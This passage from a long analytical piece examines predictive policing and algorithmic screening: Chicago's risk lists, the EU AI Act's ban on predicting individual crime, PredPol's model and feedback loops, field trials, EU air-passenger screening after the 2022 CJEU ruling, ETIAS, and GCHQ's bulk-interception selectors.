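Chief Michel Moore announced in April 2019 that the department would scrap the list, Police Magazine (2019) reported.

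### Is violence concentrated enough to justify a list?

Defenders of both programmes base their case on the fact that a small number of people are involved in much of the violence. Chicago's police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, said of the rise in shootings in 2016, "We know who's driving it." He estimated that about 1,400 people were responsible for most of the violence in a city of 2.7 million, according to America's 1st Freedom (2016), a gun-rights magazine. If he was right, focusing on them should prevent more harm and disturb fewer people than patrolling whole neighbourhoods.

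Figures from the Chicago pilot support the first part of this argument. They show homicides between March 2013 and March 2014:

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Linked to an earlier victim through arrests | about 17,750 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Other people with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| No criminal record | about 2 million | 85 | under 0.01% |

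A group can be at far higher risk than average and still contain few of the people a programme needs to reach. The first two groups made up less than 1% of the city's residents and about 17% of its homicide victims. But more than 99% of the people on the list survived the year, and saving the three who were killed would have reduced the city's homicides from 405 to 402.

Later versions were apparently better at finding them. The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months, although that count could include arrests that the list had prompted. The magazine also reported that more than 70% of the people shot in Chicago in early 2016 were on the list. If "the list" meant everyone with a score, a register of past arrests would have done about as well, since 79% of homicide victims in the pilot year had a criminal record.

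The best evidence for working with high-risk people comes from focused deterrence. In these programmes, police and community groups identify people involved in violence, warn them directly that further violence will bring swift punishment, and offer help to those who want to stop. A 2012 review by Braga and Weisburd found such programmes promising for reducing violence in a community. Saunders and colleagues caution that they chose people using local knowledge, not a predictive model, and that nearly all the studies measured crime in an area without following the people who were warned. The evidence therefore supports this way of approaching people more than it supports scoring them. Only one Chicago district tried anything like focused deterrence with the listed people during the pilot.

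The harm from a wrong selection also depends on what the selection is used for. A score accurate enough for offering people job training may not be accurate enough for a list that detectives search for suspects, because an unnecessary offer of training does little harm, while being listed unnecessarily can do a great deal.

### The European ban on predicting individual crime

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Under Recital 42, authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour, and characteristics such as nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car cannot be enough on their own.

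The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The evidence must come first, so detectives who already have evidence against a suspect may use a tool to help them weigh it. Chicago's officers, by the department's own account, started with the list and then looked for a connection to the shooting.

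In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission gives an example of a police tool it considers likely to be illegal, one that rates children as more likely to offend because a sibling or friend has a high score. The first Chicago model also judged people by their associates, but it predicted who would be killed, and the ban covers only predictions that someone will offend. The later versions predicted both and relied on people's own arrests. It is unclear whether an arrest record is enough to take a tool outside the ban. The Commission says that any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful" and leaves the question to be decided case by case. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the guidelines are not binding.

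The ban would probably not have covered LASER, because the Act applies to AI systems and analysts could add up LASER's points by hand. The ban also excludes predictions of administrative offences, so it doesn't cover a tool that looks for mistaken benefit claims, even if the tool uses nationality, as the Dutch childcare benefits model did. According to the Commission, a tax authority would normally violate the ban if it used dual nationality and number of children to look for criminal tax fraud.

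Police and probation services can still use other tools that predict individual offending, though the Act classes these tools as high-risk and requires human oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a recent case in which the Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate how likely people were to reoffend. An investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. OxRec assessed people already in the criminal justice system, so its errors could affect how the authorities treated them but did not bring new people to police attention.

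The ban does not apply to software that predicts where crime will happen without profiling individuals.

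## Predicting where to send police patrols

Chicago and Los Angeles gave officers the names of people to look for. Many departments also bought software that chose small areas of a city to patrol. The best known was PredPol, from a company founded in 2012 that later renamed itself Geolitica. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* describes such tools as an extension of hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols in the few places where much of the crime occurs. Strong evidence supports hot spots policing.

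Everyone who lives in or walks through a chosen area gets more police attention, and nobody there knows that software chose it. The prediction applies to the place, so it does not stay with people who leave, as a score on a list of people can. Officers still decide whom to stop, but only among the people who are there.

### From crime reports to 20 squares

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, published PredPol's method. The software receives the type, place and time of each crime report and uses no data about individuals. It divides the city into squares 150 metres on a side and calculates an expected crime rate for each square *n* at time *t*:

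$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

Here μ is the square's long-term crime rate, estimated from the past year's reports. Each earlier crime in the square, at time *tⁱ*, adds an increase that fades at a speed set by ω, as aftershocks do after an earthquake. θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off.

Suppose a square has a long-term rate of 0.01 crimes a day and both θ and ω are 0.1. A burglary doubles the expected rate to 0.02. After a week the rate falls to about 0.015, and after a month it is almost 0.01 again.

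This rate is the square's risk score. At the start of a shift, officers receive a map of the 20 highest-scoring squares, which they visit when they have time between calls. In the three Los Angeles police divisions that tested the software, 20 squares covered 0.4% to 1.3% of each division's area.

### How patrols can confirm their own predictions

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues reduced the feedback problem to a model with one officer and two areas. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds a ball of the same colour. The department learns nothing that day about the other area, so its records have selective labels.

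Suppose both areas have the same crime rate and five recorded crimes each. The first four days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of a visit to A | Officer goes to | Crime discovered? | Records afterwards (A : B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | Yes | 6 : 5 |
| 2 | 55% | A | Yes | 7 : 5 |
| 3 | 58% | B | No | 7 : 5 |
| 4 | 58% | A | Yes | 8 : 5 |

On day 5, the chance of a visit to A is 62%. More data will not reliably bring it back to 50%. When the true rates are equal, A's share of patrols settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. With five of each, there is about a one in three chance that one area permanently gets more than 65% of the patrols.

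An imbalance in the initial records also persists. Ensign and colleagues started with 609 past incidents for one area of Oakland, California, and 379 for another. Even if the two areas had equal crime rates, the first would keep getting about 62% of the patrols.

When the true rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference. If an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B would get 52% of the visits if patrols were proportional to crime, but in the model it ends up with 100%.

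This can take a very long time. If the model starts with five balls of each colour and adds balls at the average rates, B would have only about two-thirds of the patrols after some 15,000 discoveries. With rates this close, early luck and old records would matter more in practice. The effect happens faster when the rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day and let old records gradually disappear. Within 1,000 days the busier area was getting all the patrols, although it had only 57% of the incidents.

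Whether that outcome is a failure depends partly on the objective. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each area's share of crime. A department that only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible would send every patrol to the area with more crime. But, like the tax office that stopped auditing group B, it would not notice if crime rose in the other area.

### Correcting for where patrols went

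As a correction, Ensign and colleagues draw a second ball after each discovery and add the new record only if the two balls differ in colour. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the department discards 90% of the discoveries in A and 10% of those in B.

For example, suppose officers make 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and discover a crime on 10% of visits to each. They find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After the correction, about nine crimes remain in the data from each area, correctly reflecting the equal rates. The correction is a variant of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator used for random audits. A department could apply it by filtering the data it feeds into PredPol, without changing the software.

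A drawback of the correction is that the department in this example discards 82 of its 100 discoveries. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go. It relies on random assignment to send some patrols to every area, whereas PredPol's map always shows the 20 highest-scoring squares.

### Crimes that the public reports

A resident can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby, so public reports weaken the loop. If the model weights reports and discoveries equally, and both reflect the true rates of 10% and 11%, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B about 54% of the patrols instead of all of them. The correct share is 52%. But in their simulations of PredPol itself, the software remained prone to runaway feedback even with many public reports.

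PredPol's makers point out that it mainly used crimes the public reports, such as burglary and car theft. This is a good reply to the claim that patrols produce the data used to justify them, but the data is still incomplete. A 2019 government report found that only 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police, and willingness to report varies between groups.

Patrols can also lower the crime recorded in a square. If an officer's presence deters burglars, residents report fewer burglaries and the square falls in the ranking. More patrols produce more records of drug possession and traffic offences, however, because officers discover most of these offences themselves.

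### The Oakland drug-crime simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug offences, for which police records are especially unrepresentative. They combined a national survey of drug use with a simulated population matching Oakland's demographics, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Drug arrests, however, were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

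They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug-crime records for every day of 2011. It would have exposed Black residents to patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. When the researchers assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime in the chosen squares and added those crimes to the data, the algorithm predicted a growing gap in crime between these squares and the rest.

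The simulation shows what the algorithm does with skewed records, but not what any police department did. PredPol did not offer drug-crime predictions, and the 20% was an assumption. The estimates also placed drug use at people's homes, though some happens elsewhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer a measure independent of the police, and that the feedback would occur even if the study's map of drug use were wrong. Her point about feedback is right for offences that patrols discover, but the results are much weaker evidence about burglary.

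### The Los Angeles field trial

Mohler and colleagues tested the software in three Los Angeles divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the software and a police crime analyst separately prepared maps, and a random draw decided which set officers received. The maps looked the same, and officers did not know there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days and targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

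The software predicted where crimes would occur better than the analysts did. In one division, the researchers checked the software's map on days when officers were using the analyst's, and vice versa. The software's squares contained only 4.7% of the crimes, but that was more than the analyst's 2.1% or the 1.0% expected from randomly placed squares.

The software also kept choosing mostly the same squares, with an average of 97% unchanged the next day and 62% unchanged a month later. It did better than maps of crimes from the previous three or seven days, but a simple count of crimes over the whole year would have been a harder test.

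The evidence that the software reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimated that at average patrol levels, time spent in the squares the software chose cut crime by 7.4% compared with no such patrols. They found no statistically significant effect for the squares analysts chose. But they randomised the maps, not the time officers spent patrolling the squares. On days with more crime, officers answer more calls and have less time for the squares, so less patrol time could coincide with more crime even if patrols prevented nothing.

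A direct comparison of the randomised days avoids this problem. In the Foothill division, there were 346 crimes on the software's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. In North Hollywood, there was an average of 8.7 crimes a day on the software's days and 8.9 on the analyst's. The trial was too small to detect a difference of a few per cent, so these figures do not show that the software was useless. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, a later paper by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, acknowledges that the data cannot show that the software reduced crime more than the analysts did. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and also co-wrote the earlier paper.

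### Who was arrested

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to compare arrests of Black, Latino and white people. No group's share of arrests differed significantly between software days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the squares. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the software's squares as in the analysts', which the researchers attribute mainly to the higher crime rate in the software's squares.

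This is evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did. It cannot show that either was fair, because both could have sent officers to the same over-policed neighbourhoods. The study also did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied what happened inside PredPol's squares in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the police there added burglaries to the crimes used for the daytime predictions, which changed the map. The software kept calculating the old map in the background, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that would have been on the map without the change.

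Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 squares listed. With 24 squares per district on each shift, that is about one fewer crime per district every 14 shifts. But racial disparities in arrests grew for both serious violent crime and traffic incidents, although the evidence on traffic was only suggestive. The results also come from one jurisdiction, which may not be typical. Still, they show that crime can fall overall while police treat people in the squares more unequally.

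### The Plainfield check

Crime forecasts are hard to test because a patrol may prevent the crime the software predicted. Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, paid for Geolitica but hardly ever used it to direct patrols, so its predictions there could be tested without this problem. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared the city's crime reports with 23,631 predictions from 2018, all for map squares that no patrol had visited at the time.

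| | Predictions | Hit rate | Reported crimes | Crimes matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |

The software's predictions matched 34 of 336 reported crimes, or 10%, across all the crime types it covered. The Markup, a non-profit news outlet, called this slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

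The low hit rates partly reflect how rare these crimes are. Even if each of the 139 robberies and assaults had matched one prediction, the hit rate would have been only 2.4%. The share of crimes matched is more informative, but judging it requires knowing how many crimes randomly placed squares would have matched. The Markup did not calculate this. Its check is good evidence that an officer sent to a predicted square would almost never have found the predicted crime there. The check cannot show whether patrols would have deterred crime or how the software performed in larger cities.

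In an earlier investigation of 38 jurisdictions, The Markup had found that the predictions fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. In Plainfield, the predictions had little effect because officers ignored them. The city had agreed to pay $20,500 for the first year, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).

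### Patrol software in 2025 and 2026

Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company formerly called ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a similar product, ResourceRouter. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code for Geolitica's prediction model, so the Plainfield results do not measure ResourceRouter's accuracy. According to the digital rights group EFF, SoundThinking had also acquired HunchLab, another prediction tool.

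In April 2025, SoundThinking (2025) announced that ResourceRouter's customer base had more than doubled during 2024, and named the police in South Bend and East Chicago, Indiana, as users. The company credited new features for the growth, though some of it may have come from Geolitica's former customers. The product now also gives officers gate codes and warrant information, and lets supervisors track whether officers complete their assigned patrols. SoundThinking's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still describes it as a way to direct patrols and an alternative to "gut-based patrolling". Motorola Solutions' *AI in public safety* also tells police that machine learning can predict where crimes might occur.

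Police also use real-time crime centres, where analysts search camera footage and other data to help officers with current cases. In Police1's *'Expanding our capabilities'* (2026), an analyst in Columbia, South Carolina, said detectives were 180% more likely to make an arrest when the centre helped. The difference may be due more to which cases reach the centre than to its help, since it can help most where there is footage to search.

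Some newer programmes select drivers instead of places. Techdirt's *Predictive policing* relays a September 2026 report by 404 Media that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

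## Air passenger screening and the 2022 EU court ruling

Before a plane flies into or out of the European Union, the airline sends its passengers' booking details to the authorities. Software compares them with lists of wanted people and with patterns that investigators associate with crime, and an official reviews each match before the police act. Like SyRI, the system examines people nobody suspects. The Hague court stopped SyRI, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, allowed passenger screening to continue. Its ruling in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 21 June 2022) set detailed conditions for the software and for the people who review its matches.

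### From booking to border check

A passenger name record (PNR) is the file an airline creates when someone books a flight. It can include names, contact details, itinerary, payment method, baggage, seat number and any later changes to the booking. Airlines collect this information for their own purposes and do not have to verify it, so names may be misspelt and dates of birth are often missing.

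The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), known as the PNR Directive, requires each participating state to set up a passenger information unit. The unit receives the records of all passengers on flights between that state and countries outside the EU. States may also include flights within the EU, and by 2020 all but one had told the Commission they were doing so.

The European Commission (2020) described the procedure in a review of the directive. Records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure. Software compares them with databases such as the Schengen Information System, which contains alerts on wanted people and objects. It can also compare them with pre-determined criteria, which describe a way of travelling instead of a named person. One example is a last-minute ticket bought with cash on a route that drug traffickers often use. Other criteria cover luggage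 that does not fit the length of a stay, or a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would normally choose.

An official in the unit reviews every match and either drops it or passes the passenger's data to an authority such as the police or customs. That authority may not rely on automated processing alone to make a decision that significantly affects the passenger. Article 22 of the GDPR contains a similar rule, which the CJEU later applied to credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling.

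### What a match means for one passenger

The Commission published the percentage of passengers whom the software matched and the percentage whose data officials passed on. For every million passengers, the figures were:

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after human review | 400 | 1,100 |
| Dropped after human review | 2,100 (84%) | 4,800 (81%) |

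A passenger matched in 2019 therefore had about a 19% chance of being passed on. The CJEU cited the Commission's document when it said that at least five in six matches proved incorrect in both years, although the rounded figures for 2019 give slightly less than that. "Incorrect" is also too strong for some of the dropped matches. One state told the Commission that it discarded most matches because confirming a passenger's identity without more details was too cumbersome or even impossible, so some of those passengers may have been the people the police wanted.

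The averages combine countries with very different results. According to *Passenger data at German police many matches but far fewer hits* (2021), German police had 111,588 automated matches in 2019, of which only 1,960, or one in 57, remained after review. Similar names and missing dates of birth caused many of the false matches.

A passenger who remains under suspicion after review may still be innocent. Suppose that one passenger in 10,000 is involved in a crime of the kind the system looks for, and that the software matches 90% of these offenders. Among a million passengers, it would match 90 of the 100 offenders. If it made 5,900 matches in total, as in 2019, the other 5,810 would be innocent, even though the software had correctly ignored 99.4% of innocent passengers. A matched passenger would have a 1.5% chance of being involved. If reviewers passed on 1,100 people, including all 90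 offenders, about 92% of the 1,100 would be innocent.

The result depends heavily on the proportion of passengers who are offenders, which nobody has measured. If it were one in 1,000, the software would match 900 offenders, and they could make up 82% of the people passed on. The published figures are compatible with either case.

They also combine matches that need different kinds of review. An official reviewing a match with an arrest warrant mainly has to check that it names the same person, while one reviewing a match with a travel pattern has to judge whether the pattern is suspicious in that case. The Commission did not report separate confirmation rates for databases and criteria. It also found that in some states, police and other authorities gave the units little feedback on the passengers referred to them, so a unit could not reliably calculate its hit rate even for the people it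 had selected.

### The governments' security case

Governments argue that passenger records give the police time to prepare an arrest before a wanted person lands, and help them find offenders they do not yet know about. The Commission describes a passenger, unknown to the police, who matched criteria developed after earlier arrests of smugglers and was carrying four kilograms of heroin. In another case, records showed that three children were travelling alone. Police at their destination checked the person waiting for them, who turned out to be a convicted sex offender.

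Screening everyone also makes evasion harder. If the authorities exempted certain routes or groups of passengers, traffickers could use them. The CJEU accepted this argument for flights between the EU and other countries.

These cases show that the records can help prevent serious harm. They do not show how often this happens, because governments chose them as successes, and some came from searching old records or from databases of wanted people rather than from criteria. Heise online's *Surveillance of travel routes* reports that screening 548 million data sets in Germany in 2024 led to 1,525 arrests, or about one per 359,000 data sets. The system can still be useful at this low rate, since an automated comparison costs little and some of those arrested may have been dangerous. But border officers would probably have caught some of the wanted people at passport control anyway.

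Random searches could show whether the criteria work better than chance, but they are less practical here than in tax. If one in 10,000 passengers were an offender, customs officers would have to search 100,000 randomly chosen passengers to find about ten offenders, even if they never overlooked one. A trial would be more realistic on a few routes where smuggling is common.

### How the court narrowed the directive

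Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, had challenged the Belgian law that put the directive into effect. Belgium's Constitutional Court referred ten questions to the CJEU, including whether the directive itself was compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The CJEU found that the directive seriously interfered with privacy and data protection by creating a system of surveillance that was "continuous, untargeted and systematic". It nevertheless upheld the directive by interpreting it narrowly:

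- Authorities may use the system only against terrorism and serious crime that have at least an indirect link to air travel.
- They may compare bookings only with databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert, which excludes searching intelligence databases to build profiles of travellers.
- A state may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise it must choose particular routes, travel patterns or airports and justify the choice.
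- After six months, it may keep a passenger's record only if there is objective evidence of a risk. The Belgian law allowed five years for everyone.

The court ruled that false matches did not make the system unlawful, because it had already identified some dangerous passengers and officials reviewed every match. Verfassungsblog (2023) objects that the court never said how many false matches would be too many. The objection is fair, since a state cannot tell from the judgment whether Germany's rate of one confirmed match in 57 is acceptable. The court also acknowledged that the system may miss offenders, an error that human review cannot correct.

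### What the criteria must contain

The directive requires criteria to be "pre-determined". The CJEU concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review. For example, a system that automatically gave cash payments more weight before anyone reviewed the change would be illegal.

The criteria must also target people who might reasonably be suspected of the crimes covered, and must take account of exonerating facts as well as incriminating ones. For example, a last-minute ticket might raise suspicion, but a return booking and years of similar business trips might lower it. Officials must review the criteria regularly to reduce false matches.

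Criteria may not be based on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or several other protected characteristics. The ban also covers neutral criteria that put people with such a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, as DUO's checklist did with students with a non-European background.

Passenger information units would find it difficult to test for indirect discrimination, because they must not process data that reveal ethnic origin. The Commission argued that units cannot design criteria based on sensitive data, since they do not collect it in practice. This does not rule out indirect discrimination, because a criterion based on a route or travel agency used mainly by one community could have the same effect as one based on ethnic origin.

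### What the reviewer must be able to check

The court's second reason for excluding self-learning systems was that their opacity might make it impossible to understand why a program had matched someone. Without that understanding, a reviewer could not check the match properly and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court.

British staff who review Universal Credit advances judge the facts without knowing why the software chose a case, but they can ask the applicant for evidence. A reviewer in a passenger information unit may have little more than an unverified booking. If the software does not show what is suspicious about the booking, the reviewer has little to confirm or reject. The court also requires reviewers to look for discriminatory results, which they cannot do properly without knowing the criteria.

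States must give reviewers clear, objective rules for deciding whether a match justifies further investigation. Reviewers may pass on a passenger's data only if they find grounds for reasonable suspicion, and the unit must document the review so that others can check its lawfulness. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion. These requirements come close to meaningful human review, though the court did not specify how much time a reviewer should have.

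Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work well enough to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not reveal the criteria during the administrative procedure. Once a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at risk. This compromise between secrecy and the right to a defence, which the Dutch government did not offer for SyRI, is of little use to passengers who never learn that the software matched them. According to Verfassungsblog, the judgment implies a duty to notify people after a confirmed match, which most national laws did not expressly contain.

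### Whether a frozen model is allowed

Developers could train a model on past cases and then freeze it, so that its criteria and weights stay the same until someone replaces it. The court did not address this directly. Its ban on self-modifying systems does not clearly cover a frozen model, which does not change without human intervention. But the court also objected that such systems are hard to understand, and freezing a model does not change that.

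Suppose a frozen model gives a passenger a risk score of 0.83. If the score is the sum of visible points for a cash payment, a late booking and an unusual route, the reviewer can check each one and look for an innocent explanation, but if it comes from a neural network with millions of weights, the reviewer may know only that the number is high. On the more convincing reading of the ruling, a state could use the points model if officials had approved its criteria, while the neural network would probably fail the court's requirements for review and legal redress. Explanations of individual scores might change that if they reliably showed what had produced the match.

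Regular retraining makes the question harder. An official could approve each new version, which might satisfy the "pre-determined" requirement, but the approval would mean little if the official could not tell what had changed.

A state might also use machine learning only to suggest criteria. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* argues that some of the judgment's wording is meant to limit this use too. The case for a ban is weaker here if an official turns the suggestion into a readable rule, tests it and can explain its relevance to a crime. The selective labels problem would remain, since records of caught smugglers cover only passengers whom officers chose to search.

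### National rulings and the 2025 regulations

In December 2022, an administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled that Germany's federal police had processed passengers' data unlawfully. Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. The Commission, by contrast, acknowledged "huge operational challenges" for member states and said it did not intend to take legal action against them for the time being, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*. Agence Europe's *‘PNR’ directive* reported that in March 2025, nearly three years after the judgment, the European Data Protection Board was still advising states on how to select flights and limit storage to six months.

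Two regulations published in January 2025, one for border checks and one for law enforcement, require airlines to collect more reliable identity details, known as advance passenger information. These details come from the passport or identity card and include the date of birth, which the Commission expects to prevent many false matches with databases. They will reduce false matches with criteria much less, because an innocent passenger who paid cash for a late ticket still fits the pattern. The recitals of the law-enforcement regulation, reproduced by Lexaris, also describe passenger data as essential for finding high-risk travellers whom the police do not yet know.

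Governments meanwhile want to screen more journeys. In February 2026, heise online reported on a Council document that proposed wider use of data from ships, long-distance buses and international trains. The document also suggested using passenger data for border management and migration control, which the PNR Directive does not allow. New EU rules on sharing passenger data with Iceland and Switzerland took effect on 1 December 2026 (Nandkeolyar, 2026, *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland*).

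### The screening rules of ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen people who do not need a visa, such as British and American tourists, before they travel. The EU has repeatedly postponed its launch. Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, attributed the latest delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings. By mid-October ETIAS still had no launch date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, considered a start in 2026 unlikely.

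Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, software will compare each application with databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. If it finds no match, the system will grant the authorisation automatically. If it finds one, staff at the EU border agency Frontex will verify it, and officials in a member state will then decide on the application. As with Universal Credit advances, people will decide only the cases that the software refers to them.

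The ETIAS regulation calls its screening rules an algorithm for profiling. They combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation to find applicants who may pose a security, illegal immigration or epidemic risk. These indicators describe who applicants are more than what they have done, whereas the CJEU suggested looking at how passengers prepare for and undertake a journey. The regulation bans indicators based on ethnic origin or religion, but nationality and place of residence can act as proxies for ethnic origin. It also forbids officials from automatically refusing an application because of a match. The 2022 judgment interpreted a different law, though the Charter rights behind it also apply to ETIAS.

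Officials may base the screening rules partly on groups' past rates of overstaying, refusal at the border and refusal by ETIAS. Overstaying is the soundest of these measures if the Entry/Exit System records everyone's arrivals and departures. Refusals are more likely to create a feedback loop, because a rule that sends more of one city's applicants to an official may itself raise that city's refusal rate.

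## Search terms in bulk interception of communications

In bulk interception, an intelligence agency taps internet cables, and its computers determine which few of the intercepted messages an analyst can read. The computers pick out these messages using selectors, which are search terms such as an email address or phone number.

The Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the British parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, described the procedure at GCHQ, the UK's agency for intercepting communications. Its published report explains each step but blacks out nearly all the figures.

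### From the cable to the analyst

Most international internet traffic travels through fibre-optic cables, each divided into channels called bearers. One transatlantic cable carried 47 bearers, and there were about 100,000 bearers worldwide. GCHQ could access a small percentage of them and had the resources to process only some of those at a time. It sampled the traffic for a few seconds or minutes and chose the bearers most likely to carry useful intelligence.

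GCHQ then used two main methods to pick out messages. One used strong selectors, which the committee calls "simple selectors". These are identifiers tied to a particular target, such as an email address. Computers compared all the traffic on the tapped bearers with the list of selectors, kept every match and immediately discarded everything else.

The other method, which ran on fewer bearers, used complex queries. Like the criteria for screening air passengers, these describe behaviour without naming anyone, and they can find people GCHQ does not yet know about. Simple rules discarded most of the traffic, and the rest stayed in the system for a few days while computers searched it for combinations of perhaps three or four criteria. The committee blacked out the real criteria, but a query might look for messages sent from one region through a particular encrypted service with a certain type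 of file attached.

Messages that matched a complex query went onto an index, which analysts saw as a list similar to a search engine's results page. They chose which items to open and could not open anything not on the list.

| Step | What happened | What the committee published |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of bearers | GCHQ tapped those most likely to be useful | About 100,000 exist; number tapped blacked out |
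| Strong selectors | Computers kept only matches | Billions of items passed each day; number kept blacked out |
| Rules and complex queries | Computers discarded most traffic, then indexed the matches | "The majority" discarded at the first step; number indexed blacked out |
| Ranking and reading | Analysts examined the most promising items | Some thousands a day; exact number blacked out |

The committee blacked out the number of items read each day but left the word "thousand" after it, so the number was presumably below a million. Thousands of billions of communications crossed the internet each day, so analysts would have read fewer than one in a million. The ratio is this small partly because GCHQ tapped so few of the world's bearers. The committee did not publish the share of messages on the tapped bearers that computers kept, which would better measure how selective the search terms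 were.

Strong selectors alone produced more messages than analysts could handle. A further sorting step, which the committee calls triage, determined which would be most useful. Analysts never looked at the vast majority, so even a known target's intercepted messages usually went unread. The description of how triage worked is also blacked out.

According to the committee, combining criteria makes false positives much less likely. It also means that more relevant messages are missed. Suppose a day's traffic contains ten million innocent messages and 100 relevant ones, and each criterion matches 1% of the innocent messages and 80% of the relevant ones. A query with one criterion would return 80 relevant messages among 100,000 innocent ones. If the criteria were independent, a query that required three to match would return 51 relevant messages and only ten innocent ones, but it would miss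 49 relevant messages instead of 20.

GCHQ would find it hard to measure what its search terms miss. A tax authority can audit returns at random, but an agency that sampled its discarded traffic would have to read the private messages of people nobody suspected, and discarding is supposed to prevent that intrusion.

### When does the intrusion begin?

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the scale of bulk interception programmes. Campaign groups and journalists then brought the case *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, in which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights (2021) had to consider at what point interception interferes with a person's right to privacy.

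The British government argued that meaningful interference began only when a message reached the index or an analyst examined it. Until then, the government said, the message lay in an "amorphous soup" of data and soon disappeared. This reasonably describes what happens to most people's messages. Nobody learns anything from a message that a computer discards within a second, and its sender faces no consequences.

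The applicants replied that the intercepted data resembled a "well organised and indexed library" because computers could search it quickly. They argued that automatic processing made the intrusion worse. They wanted a judge or another independent body to approve selectors in advance, and they wanted agencies to have objective grounds for suspicion before searching for a particular person.

Critics also argue more broadly that a computer match is the decision to watch someone. This is largely right for complex queries, since nobody had singled the person out before the match. When an analyst enters a strong selector, such as an email address, the analyst has already decided to watch that person, and each match carries out the decision. In both cases the person is chosen before an analyst reads anything, so a rule that governs only reading applies too late to affect that choice.

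The court treated bulk interception as a gradual process with four stages: intercepting and initially storing messages, applying selectors, examining the selected messages, and keeping or sharing the results. The right to privacy applies at every stage, and the interference increases with each one. The court did not consider the interference "particularly significant" when messages are intercepted and immediately discarded, but it rejected the idea that privacy is at stake only when a human looks at them.

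The court took a similar view of communications data, which show who contacted whom, when and where. GCHQ kept much of these data for up to several months, even when they matched no selector, because analysts used them to discover unknown threats. The court was not persuaded by the government's view that these data were less sensitive than the content of messages, since they can reveal a person's movements and social contacts.

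### What the court required of selectors

The court allowed states to intercept communications in bulk without reasonable suspicion against each person affected, because the purpose is often to discover threats. But it required safeguards at every stage. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation and must know its purpose and which bearers the agency is likely to tap.

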